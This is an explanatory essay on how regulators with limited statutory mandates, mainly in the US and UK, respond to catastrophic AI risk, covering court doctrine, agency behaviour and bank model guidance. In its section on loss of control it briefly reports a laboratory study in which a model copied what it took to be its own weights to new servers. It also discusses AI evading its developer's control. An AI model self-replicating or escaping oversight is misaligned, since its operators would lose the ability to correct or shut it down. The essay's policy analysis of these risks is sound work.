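# How regulators with limited mandates handle catastrophic AI risks

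## What a regulator's mandate covers, and which AI dangers fall outside it

A regulator is a public body, such as a bank supervisor, medicines agency or telecoms commission, that polices an industry, product or activity under powers granted by law. Most regulators are older than modern artificial intelligence (AI), and their founding laws name banks, drugs or networks rather than AI systems. Governments in the United Kingdom and the United States have nonetheless left much of the oversight of AI to them. In the UK, according to the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* explainer, a 2023 white paper set out common principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, but put off strengthening and clarifying their mandates until Parliament had time. In the US, Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, saw no short- or medium-term prospect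 of a single agency for AI.

Relying on existing regulators makes sense for a biased lending model or a faulty diagnostic tool, since agencies already regulate lending and medical devices. It is much less clear who deals with an AI system that could help kill large numbers of people, or one that its own makers cannot switch off. An agency's power to act on such a system depends first on its statute.

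### How a statute bounds an agency

An agency's mandate is the set of tasks and powers it is given by the law that sets it up, which American lawyers call its organic statute. The statute limits the mandate in three ways. It gives the agency a purpose, such as keeping banks sound. It specifies which firms, products or activities the agency can regulate. And it specifies which tools the agency can use, such as binding rules, licences, inspections, orders and fines.

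An agency can work on AI without having the power to compel anyone to do anything. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards body, publishes AI guidance that companies often follow, but Sharma and Rozenshtein point out that it has no direct power to make rules, investigate or enforce.

Purpose and jurisdiction together limit a bank regulator's mandate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks in the US. In the U.S. Code's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* section, Congress charges it with assuring the "safety and soundness" of the institutions "subject to its jurisdiction". That sentence does not direct the Office to pursue outside threats to those institutions.

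*The general prohibition*, a section of the UK's main financial services statute, sets the perimeter of regulation by banning anyone from carrying on a regulated financial activity unless they are authorised or exempt. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises many of the firms involved, but Government and Parliament decide which activities are regulated. The FCA's powers can also vary from firm to firm. Its perimeter report of March 2026 describes a group of lenders and safe-custody providers whose money-laundering controls the FCA may check, but which are not subject to its conduct and consumer protection rules.

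For medicines, the timing of the regulator's control matters most. Under the U.S. Code's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) section, the mission of the US Food and Drug Administration includes acting on the marketing of regulated products and ensuring that drugs are safe and effective. Its best-known instrument is a licence: under the Code's *New drugs* section, no one may introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. A company that invents a drug and keeps it in the laboratory has not yet broken this rule.

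Congress created the Federal Communications Commission partly to promote "safety of life and property through the use of wire and radio communications" (U.S. Code, *Purposes of chapter; Federal Communications Commission created*). This purpose covers only the kind of safety that communications can provide. Sharma and Rozenshtein use the agency to show how gaps arise, since it might have authority over AI in telecommunications but none over AI in health care or finance. They add that US courts increasingly read such statutes narrowly, which makes the gaps harder to close by interpretation.

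### Catastrophic risk, loss of control and autonomous replication

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system causes or enables harm on the scale of mass casualties or the breakdown of essential systems. Most of the concern is about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the frontier developers that make them.

California put numbers on the idea in Senate Bill 53, a law of September 2025. Under the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, the threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

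- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's law counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such thresholds lose their value if developers improve models by means other than larger training runs. The law provides for a yearly review of the definition, with the first due by January 2027.

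Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Experts differ on the exact threshold. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), it is enough that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, uses a stricter definition, in which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

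Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared the definitions of loss of control and proposed three degrees of it. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and may cost a great deal to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The EU's wider definition is more useful to a regulator, because an order to the developer can only help while somebody can still carry it out.

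"Loss of control" also has older meanings, which can mislead an official reading a briefing. Stix and colleagues found that in cybersecurity documents it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. In car safety it can mean a vehicle swinging off the driver's intended path, and in aviation an aircraft leaving its flight path. Each agency has remedies for its own version of the problem, but none of them were designed for a system that resists correction.

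Some definitions are broader. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers scenarios with one AI system or many, whether accidental or intentional, and includes people passively ceding control. The definition above doesn't cover passive ceding, because a system may not be acting against anyone's wishes when people have handed their decisions to it.

Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help. A model can have this ability without any loss of control, since a researcher might order it to replicate as a test. The danger is that copies on unmonitored machines are hard to find and shut down. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not yet reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.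 It also described a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers.

That judgement quickly became outdated. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed agents with high levels of cyber autonomy among the new research findings, though it treated the evidence as relevant to component skills, not to full loss of control. Experts still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Some expect that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour or that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, while others consider human extinction plausible.

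### Why these dangers fit the bounds badly

The first mismatch is with the perimeter, because training a frontier model does not make a company a bank, a drug maker or a phone carrier. The FCA lists general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude among the issues outside its perimeter, although a model deployed specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside. The FCA says it worries that consumers will take financial guidance from general-purpose chatbots without access to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme.

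Financial regulators can gain oversight of an AI supplier indirectly, if UK finance depends on it and the Treasury designates it as a critical third party. As of March 2026, the Treasury had not begun designating suppliers but expected to do so within twelve months. Designation would depend on how the supplier's failure would affect the financial system, not on whether its models are dangerous in general.

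British officials know that AI is making the FCA's regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what it oversees, harder to maintain. In April 2026, the minister responsible and the FCA's chief executive agreed that the Treasury and the FCA should study AI's effect on the perimeter (HM Treasury, 2026). In July, FCA executive director Sheldon Mills made "Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter" the first of seven recommendations in *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (FCA, 2026). According to *The Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, this means reviewing now how general-purpose models influence consumers' financial decisions, and seeking direct powers in the long term. Even the larger perimeter would exist to protect users of financial services.

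A licence that applies at the point of sale also comes too late if the harm begins while the developer is still training or testing the model on its own computers. California's law addresses this by defining catastrophic risk to cover a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" and by requiring large frontier developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. Few older statutes give a sector agency access to comparable information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of what developers know about their data, safety problems and internal test results stays undisclosed. A bank examiner can ask a bank for its files on an AI model, but the developer holds the most important ones.

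Harm from AI can also spread across sectors. The same report lists energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms among the critical environments where a misbehaving AI system could do the most damage. One system could affect all of them at once. Each agency covers the damage in its own sector, so all of them could do their jobs well without anyone being responsible for the common cause. That leaves a coverage gap, a part of the risk on which no agency has the power, information or capacity to act in time. Caputo observes that frontier AI laws often supplement sectoral rules, so that sector regulators can concentrate on what they know best. Where those laws are weak or missing, sector regulators provide most of the oversight that exists.

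Limited mandates fit some AI dangers better than others. Stix and colleagues argue that the most practical way to reduce the risk today is to control things outside the model: where an organisation deploys it, what tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Regulated firms make many of those choices. A supervisor with suitable powers over a bank's controls could require a human signature before any AI agent moves large sums. This would help protect against a system that goes wrong in use, but not against one that goes wrong on the developer's own servers.

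### Four responses and two tests

An agency that faces a danger of this kind has four options, which differ in whether the agency acts on someone it already regulates and whether it names another body as responsible.

| Response | What the agency does | Acts on someone it already regulates? | Names another body as responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recasting | Describes the danger as a kind it already handles and uses undisputed powers | Yes | No |
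| Stretching | Reads its statute to reach persons or acts that it had not been applied to before | Usually not | No |
| Leaving out | Takes no position, or expressly excludes the danger from a rule | Does not act | No |
| Deferring | Points to another body, or to the legislature, as the one that should act | Does not act | Yes |

The second row includes the word "usually" because an agency can also stretch a power over a firm it already regulates, by applying it to conduct the power had never covered. The test in that case is whether anyone could seriously dispute that use of the power. Leaving a subject out is the hardest response to establish, because a subject missing from one document may simply belong in another. Deferring is easier to spot. The FCA, for instance, writes that it is for Government and Parliament to decide whether companies should have a legal right to a payment account.

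One agency can also respond in different ways to different parts of the same danger, so the tests have to be run on each part separately. In May 2026, for example, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They wrote that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and scale and at lower cost. They therefore wanted regulated firms to be able to find, rank and fix more vulnerabilities faster, with automation where appropriate. They also wanted boards to understand the risk and firms to monitor their suppliers and open-source software.

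The cyber risk to banks clearly passes the first test. The authorities addressed every request to firms they already supervised, under existing rules on operational resilience, and stated in a footnote that the note was not meant to introduce new expectations. This is recasting, because they treated a new source of danger as a reason to do familiar things faster.

The authorities asked nothing of the model's developer, so they took no action, old or new, on the model itself. As for the second test, the statement did refer firms to another body, the National Cyber Security Centre (the UK's technical authority on cyber security), but for guidance on defending themselves. It did not identify the Centre, or anyone else, as responsible for what the models can do. The response therefore left out that part of the danger. A lack of legal power may explain this for the FCA and the Bank, but it is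 a weaker explanation for the Treasury, a government department that can propose legislation.

Small changes to the statement would have changed the classification. If the authorities had also asked Parliament to give some body power over frontier developers, they would have been deferring on the model while still recasting the cyber risk. If they had ordered the developer to delay the model's release on the grounds that financial stability was at stake, they would have been stretching.

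## How far the law lets an agency read an old statute

When a US agency stretches an old statute to justify an order, a company that receives the order can sue. A judge then decides whether Congress gave the agency the power it used. If Congress did not, the court sets the order aside, however serious the danger it was meant to address.

An agency has only the powers that Congress delegates to it, so every lawsuit of this kind depends on the wording of a statute, usually an old one. The statutes in the five main cases below date from 1938 to 1977.

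### Who decides what an unclear law means

For forty years agencies had an advantage in these lawsuits. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 ruling, a judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

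Agencies still have some latitude in interpreting statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). Judges can still give weight to an agency's view, especially one formed around the time Congress passed the law. Congress can also expressly leave a decision to an agency, and then judges check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Neither point helps agencies much with frontier AI, since no agency had a view on AI models in 1938 or 1944.

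The change matters most in the lower courts. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, but lower courts relied on the doctrine until it ended. The Congressional Research Service thought agencies might respond by limiting their broader readings of statutes. Sharma and Rozenshtein expected AI rules to face more lawsuits and companies to be more willing to resist them.

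### Five attempts that failed

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance, even if the words of the statute could support its reading. The Supreme Court formally adopted the doctrine in 2022, but the idea goes back at least to an earlier case about cigarettes.

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over tobacco. Its statute covers drugs and devices, which it defines to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The agency reasoned that nicotine has such effects, that manufacturers know it, and that a cigarette is a device for delivering the drug. It then restricted sales and advertising to young people. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*.

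The opinion, reprinted in LSU Law's *Reading a case closely*, did not dispute the harm from tobacco, which the FDA put at more than 400,000 deaths a year. The justices accepted the agency's broad reading of "intended" for the sake of argument, but objected that its claim of authority over tobacco did not fit the rest of the law. The FDA may only allow products that are safe, and it had found cigarettes unsafe, so if it had authority over them, it would have had to ban them. Congress had instead passed several laws regulating tobacco, knowing that the FDA had always denied having authority over it.

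The FDA lost *Brown & Williamson* while *Chevron* was still in force. Its earlier denials that it had authority over tobacco counted against it, which should worry any agency that now tells the public it has no power over frontier models. Congress gave the FDA that authority in 2009, nine years after the ruling, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*.

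Agencies suffered two more defeats in court during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, banned many evictions under section 361(a) of a 1944 law. This section authorises regulations to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. It lists examples such as inspection, fumigation and pest extermination, and ends with "other measures" that may be necessary.

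In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the majority held that the listed examples limit the general power. Each example targets the disease itself, while evictions affect its spread only "downstream", because some evicted tenants might move to another state while infected. The majority added that the eviction ban covered at least 80% of the country, and that no regulation under the section had come close to that scope since 1944. Earlier regulations had mostly quarantined people or banned the sale of disease-carrying animals, such as small turtles with salmonella.

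Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, thought the list was meant to add to the CDC's powers. He pointed out that the same section allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. Although the case reached the justices as an emergency application, without full briefing or argument, the majority wrote that it was "difficult to imagine" the landlords losing.

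Five months later the Court blocked an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that told large employers to require vaccination, or masks and weekly tests, for about 84 million workers. OSHA's statute allows emergency standards against "grave danger" from "new hazards". According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, the majority held that the statute covers workplace dangers, and that people face COVID-19 everywhere. OSHA could still regulate risks specific to certain jobs. The three dissenters answered that the majority's limit appears nowhere in the statute.

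On the same day, the Court upheld a vaccination rule for millions of healthcare workers in *Biden v. Missouri*. That rule also relied on general words about safety, but it applied to healthcare facilities, where the federal government already required workers to take various precautions. The two rulings suggest that an agency can take large, new action if it stays close to the people and dangers it normally deals with.

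*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the first Supreme Court majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can set emission limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades the agency had taken that to mean cleaner equipment and practices at each plant. In 2015 it decided that the best system included shifting generation across the whole grid from coal to gas and renewables, which would cut coal's share of electricity from 38% to 27% by 2030.

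The majority gave several reasons for doubt, set out in the text of the ruling that FindLaw publishes:

- The EPA had found a new power in vague words, in a section it had used only a handful of times since 1970.
- Congress had declined to enact a similar programme itself.
- The agency had admitted that electricity transmission and storage were outside its traditional expertise.

The ruling did not settle how big a question must be to count as major. A Cato Institute essay, *West Virginia v. EPA*, criticized the ruling for giving lower courts little guidance. The clearest way to predict an outcome is still to compare a new order with those the Court has already struck down.

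The most recent of the five cases involved the President. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports, among other things, in a national emergency that stems largely from abroad. In 2025, President Trump became the first president to use it to impose tariffs, which applied to almost every trading partner. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. They reasoned that tariffs are taxes, and that when Congress delegates the power to tax imports, it does so explicitly and with limits.

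The six justices who ruled against the tariffs disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it in part. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson found it unnecessary because ordinary statutory interpretation led to the same answer. The law professor Ronald Levin argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may now matter less, partly because Justice Barrett treats it as a form of ordinary interpretation. A weaker doctrine would not help agencies much, because the tariffs would have failed without it and a judge who owes an agency no deference can reject a strained reading just as easily.

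### Why refusing to act is safer

Courts treat a refusal to act very differently. The main precedent, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), also involved the FDA. Death row prisoners asked the agency to stop states from using certain drugs in lethal injections, because it had never approved them for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose where to use its staff and money, and that it does not coerce anyone when it does nothing.

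Congress can create an exception by writing a statute that tells the agency when it must enforce. The Court also left open two situations: an agency that refuses to enforce only because it wrongly believes it lacks jurisdiction, and an agency with a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties.

A refusal to make a rule is easier to challenge than a refusal to enforce one. In 1999 a group of organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and in 2003 the agency refused. It cited the tobacco case to argue that it lacked the authority, and said it would not regulate even if it could. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five of the nine justices disagreed. They held that greenhouse gases fell within the law's broad definition of an air pollutant, and that regulating them, unlike regulating cigarettes, would not lead to a ban that Congress had ruled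 out.

The Court told the EPA that if it declined to regulate, it had to give reasons grounded in the statute, for example that the gases do not contribute to climate change or that it could not yet tell whether they do. It did not order the agency to regulate. Judges can order an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action, and a broad duty to protect the public is not specific enough.

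An agency that stretches its statute creates an opponent with money, lawyers and an obvious injury, but one that does nothing about a possible catastrophe usually does not. Anyone who sues must show a concrete injury of their own, and the catastrophe has not happened yet. Massachusetts met this requirement in its suit against the EPA partly because it was a state that was already losing coastline.

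The timing is also lopsided. The Supreme Court blocked OSHA's rule ten weeks after the agency published it. In the greenhouse gas case, the ruling came more than seven years after the petition, and it only required the EPA to reconsider.

Some orders based on a stretched reading of a statute last long enough to have an effect. The CDC's eviction ban lasted almost a year, with a short break. The government collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs before it lost in court. An agency that wanted only a few months' delay from an AI developer might get it, unless a judge suspended the order at the start. An agency's new leaders can also drop a stretched reading without a court forcing them to, as those at the Federal Communications Commission did in 2025 with a ruling on network security.

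### The position in the UK

The UK has no major questions doctrine, but its courts also strike down decisions that go beyond a public body's statutory powers (*ultra vires*). Judges may read an old statute to cover new technology if that fits Parliament's purpose. In *Quintavalle* (2003), the House of Lords held that a 1990 law on embryos covered cloned ones, although the law's definition mentioned fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve. That is more generous than the American cases, but an AI model is much less like a bank than a cloned embryo is like a fertilised one. Statutory objectives also guide how a regulator uses its powers. The FCA must, so far as reasonably possible, act in ways that advance its objectives, which include protecting consumers and market integrity. Many regulators must also "have regard to" economic growth, which means they have to consider it properly, but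 this duty does not dictate their decisions or give them new powers. A regulator that ignores its objectives can lose in court, but one that considers a danger and gives sensible reasons for leaving it alone will probably win.

### A worked example: an order to stop training

Suppose the CDC learns that a company is training a model that might help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and orders the company to stop. This is a good test case because section 361(a) is about preventing disease and is broadly worded.

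The CDC first has to show that its statute authorizes the order. Section 361(a) covers diseases that enter from abroad or spread between states. A contagious pathogen made in one state could easily reach another, so the CDC could argue that the order prevents interstate spread. But the section was written for existing diseases, and here there is no infected person, animal or object.

A judge would then read the section without deferring to the CDC. The eviction ban failed because its link to disease was too indirect, and a training run's link is even less direct. The run would have to produce a model with the dangerous ability, and somebody would have to get access to the model, get past its safeguards, make the pathogen in a laboratory, and release it. The CDC could reply that stopping a pathogen is much closer to its job than regulating rents, and that the section does allow "other measures".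 That is reasonable, but it depends on roughly Justice Breyer's reading of those words, which got three votes.

The CDC's expertise would only partly help. A judge might trust its scientists on whether a set of instructions would produce a working pathogen, but they would have less authority on whether a half-trained model is likely to provide such instructions, or whether stopping the training run is the right remedy.

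It is harder to say whether the order raises a major question. An order covering one training run at one company is far narrower than a rule for 84 million workers. But in the eviction case, the U.S. Supreme Court also considered what else the CDC's reading would permit, and asked whether the agency could order free grocery deliveries or free high-speed internet. A judge could likewise ask whether the CDC might also halt a biology course or a sale of computer chips, since either might help somebody make a pathogen. The CDC would do best with a short order limited to one model and backed by test results.

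Even an agency with the power to act has to use it reasonably. The claim that a model "might help" is a weak basis for an order. The CDC would need evidence that this model gives people substantially more help than they could get elsewhere, and the company would hold most of that evidence.

The order would probably fail on an ordinary reading of section 361(a), without a judge needing to apply the major questions doctrine. The CDC would face much less legal risk by tightening the rules for laboratories it already oversees because they hold dangerous pathogens. This would be recasting, and it would not restrict the model itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* lists the programme behind those rules among the less promising ways to oversee frontier models.

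If the CDC did nothing, a lawsuit to force it to act would almost certainly fail. Under Section 361(a), the agency "is authorized" to make regulations but is not required to. If campaigners petitioned for a rule on AI training, the CDC could answer that it lacks the authority and cite its defeat in court over its eviction moratorium as proof.

### Emergency and national security statutes

An agency should not expect courts to treat it more leniently merely because it has declared an emergency. The government has argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergency laws, because they use broad language to cover emergencies nobody can predict. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2023, when it struck down a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt under an emergency statute. Chief Justice Roberts rejected it again in the tariff case, though only two other justices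 joined that part of his opinion.

The law is less settled for foreign affairs and national security. In his dissent in the tariff case, Justice Kavanaugh argued that Congress deliberately gives presidents wide discretion in these fields, and that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. He counted six justices who would not apply it there: the three dissenters and the three who do not recognise it in any field. Justice Gorsuch would make an exception only where the President also has independent power under the Constitution. Kavanaugh called the issue "at least an open question", and no majority has resolved it.

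Even without the doctrine, a national security order still has to fit the words of its statute. The Institute for Law & AI surveyed the federal powers that might reach frontier models and concluded that they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing those models. The powers it found most promising included defence production law, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The last requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, so it would be a poor fit for an American company training a model on its own computers. It also has exceptions for "information" that might cover model weights.

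Most of these powers belong to the President or the Commerce Department, so a health or banking regulator cannot use them. They can also be harder to challenge in court. Congress exempted decisions under the main export control statute from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so there were fewer legal grounds for contesting the export-control order that the Commerce Department issued to Anthropic in June 2026.

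## Why agencies leave unassigned dangers alone

Courts rarely penalise an agency for doing nothing, but that only partly explains agencies' inaction. Agencies also neglect dangers they clearly have the power to address. Several political scientists and law professors have tried to explain why, mostly by studying agencies that fight crime, manage forests or regulate power stations. Their theories predict different responses from regulators to a danger that no statute mentions.

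### Four accounts of how agencies behave

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agency heads usually care less about gaining new powers than about autonomy, meaning a secure area of work with few rivals and few hostile critics. They often refuse unfamiliar tasks because such tasks need different staff, attract new enemies and bring blame if they go wrong. For example, J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for decades, kept it out of drug enforcement partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt his agents.

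According to Wilson, an agency will take responsibility for a new danger if its existing staff can handle it with their usual methods. A bank examiner knows how to check whether a bank has tested its backup systems. Judging whether an AI model might deceive its developer takes different skills, so Wilson's theory predicts that a bank supervisor will avoid that job. It also predicts that agencies will resist rivals that try to regulate the same area.

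The law professor Eric Biber argues in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that when an agency has several statutory goals, work on the measurable ones crowds out work on the others, especially when the goals conflict. Officials have limited time, and their superiors can most easily reward what they can measure. The US Forest Service, for example, could count the timber it sold much more easily than it could assess the health of wildlife, and for decades it favoured timber.

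Biber's theory predicts that an agency will neglect a danger, even one a statute clearly assigns to it, if the agency also has a more visible job. Preventing rare catastrophes is among the hardest goals to measure, because a year in which an agency prevented one looks just like a year in which there was nothing to prevent. One possible remedy is to let a second agency, whose main job is the neglected goal, check the first agency's decisions.

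Another law professor, William Buzbee, wrote in 2003 about problems that many bodies could each partly address. He called this situation a "regulatory commons", by analogy with a shared pasture that nobody looks after. Voters cannot tell whom to blame for such a problem, so regulators face few consequences for leaving it alone. A regulator that does act has little hope of getting the credit, and it cannot control the others, whose decisions may make its rules ineffective. Buzbee therefore expected regulators to be especially reluctant to change the status quo when responsibility is fragmented.

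This theory fits an AI system that damages several sectors at once, but it fits a developer's training run less well, because the problem there is too few potential regulators rather than too many.

In *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014), Jody Freeman and David Spence found agencies more adaptable than these theories suggest. They examined two agencies working with laws that Congress had stopped updating. The EPA was applying the Clean Air Act to climate change, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission was applying a 1935 statute to modern electricity markets. Both agencies acted, but carefully, paying attention to the White House, Congress and the courts. Freeman and Spence thought this was generally better than letting the statutes become outdated.

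Their evidence is a limited guide to AI. They chose two agencies that had acted, so the article cannot show how often agencies do nothing. Both agencies were also dealing with new problems caused by companies they already regulated, such as utilities and carmakers, whereas most AI developers are unfamiliar to sector regulators. Courts have also become less receptive to this kind of agency action since 2014. In 2016 the Supreme Court upheld the energy regulator's rule on paying customers to use less power, but it later rejected the EPA's power plant plan and *Chevron*.

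Freeman and Spence's two cases mostly fit Wilson's theory, because the agencies kept working with familiar industries. The theories differ more about dangers that come from an unfamiliar company and require unfamiliar skills, such as loss of control at a frontier AI developer.

### Derivatives before 2008

The derivatives market offers a good test because one agency tried to address a danger there that no one had clearly assigned. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, while banks and large companies negotiate others privately, or "over the counter".

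In the 1990s, several US agencies could claim authority over parts of the private derivatives market. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulated futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated securities, and bank supervisors oversaw many of the dealers. No agency oversaw the whole market, and in 1993 the CFTC exempted many of the contracts from most of its rules.

On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, published a "concept release" to ask whether the market had changed enough to need new rules. It asked about record-keeping, capital and disclosure, among other things, but did not propose a rule. The same day, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction.

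The CFTC's opponents had a serious legal argument. The law required most futures to trade on an exchange, so if private contracts counted as futures, a company that had lost money on one might persuade a court that it was void. They argued that even asking whether these contracts were futures could unsettle contracts worth trillions of dollars. The CFTC replied that its release did not change the legal status of any existing contract.

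That September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed while holding derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for fourteen financial firms to rescue it with about $3.6 billion. A month later, Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on the private market until the following March. Born left in 1999. That November, her successor and the other three officials' agencies recommended that Congress exclude most of these contracts from the CFTC's statute, and Congress did so in December 2000.

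The face value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide then grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to about $673 trillion in June 2008. The insurance group AIG had sold huge numbers of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, and could not meet its obligations when the mortgage market fell. The US government committed up to $182 billion to support it. The official inquiry into the crisis called the 2000 law "a key turning point", although its four Republican members dissented from the report. In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC and the SEC power over most of the market.

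Buzbee's theory explains the incentives in this case well. The CFTC was blamed immediately for raising the question, while the agencies that preferred the status quo faced no consequences for ten years. But the theory is about neglect, and the gap in derivatives regulation was largely deliberate. Senior officials believed that sophisticated traders could police one another, and they persuaded Congress to write that belief into law.

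Wilson's theory fits the CFTC better than it fits the CFTC's opponents. Private derivatives competed with the futures exchanges that the CFTC regulated, so the subject was close to its core work. The CFTC's opponents were partly defending their own influence, but they did not want to regulate private derivatives themselves.

Biber's theory fits the AIG case best. The law of 2000 closed off one way to regulate the swaps, but the Office of Thrift Supervision still had another. Because AIG owned a savings bank, the office oversaw the whole group. Most of its work concerned ordinary savings banks, however, and it paid too little attention to the swaps. In 2009 its acting director told senators that, with hindsight, it should have made AIG stop selling them sooner.

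An agency thinking of asking the public about catastrophic AI risk might worry about a repeat of 1998. If other agencies and the industry object, Congress could take away powers the agency may already have. That possibility makes staying quiet more attractive, even to officials who take the AI risk seriously.

### Silence, exclusion and postponement

An agency can leave a danger out in several ways, and outsiders can learn more from some of them than from others.

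| Form | What the agency does | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Publishes nothing about the danger | Very little, since the agency may lack power, staff or interest, or may not have noticed |
| Express exclusion | States that a rule or guidance does not cover the danger | The agency considered the danger and knowingly left it out |
| Postponement | Promises to return to the danger later | Little until the agency either returns to it or lets the promise lapse |

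An agency can both exclude and postpone dangers in the same document. Promising to return to them is easy, so the useful evidence is whether the agency set a date, named a next step and took that step.

### The request to list powers over AI

US agencies have already had a chance to say what legal powers they have over AI. In February 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which told agencies to review their authorities over AI applications. In November 2020, the White House budget office instructed regulatory agencies to write plans that would "identify any statutory authorities specifically governing agency regulation of AI applications".

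The Department of Health and Human Services appears to have been the only agency to respond in detail, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho found in a white paper that 88% of the agencies they examined had not published a plan identifying their powers over AI, and blamed a "leadership vacuum and capacity gap". In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, they also checked 45 requirements from two executive orders and a statute on AI, and could verify that the government had carried out fewer than 40% of them.

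Most of the silent agencies probably had powers they could have listed. In 2024 the Center for American Progress and the policy group Governing for Impact reviewed the statutes of a sample of agencies, including nine financial bodies, and made more than 80 recommendations for using existing powers on AI. They did not assess how well each recommendation would hold up in court, so some of those powers may be weaker than they look.

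The theories offer plausible reasons for the silence. A list of powers brings an agency no visible success, as Biber would point out, and it invites outsiders to demand that the agency use those powers, which Wilson's executives would dislike. The plans were also due in May 2021, four months after a new president took office, so officials may simply have dropped the previous administration's paperwork.

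The missing replies are therefore weak evidence that agencies were avoiding AI on purpose. They are even weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the request concerned applications of AI in general and an agency could have answered it fully without considering loss of control. But a complete set of replies would have helped the White House see which dangers no agency thought it could address.

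### Generative AI and the bank model guidance

The bank regulators left AI out much more openly. Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate losses in a recession. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on building, testing and checking these models, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance (Federal Reserve SR 26-2; OCC Bulletin 2026-13).

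The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers statistical models and simpler kinds of AI. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The agencies' only stated reason is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They say each bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for anything the guidance leaves out, and they do not name another public body to do this.

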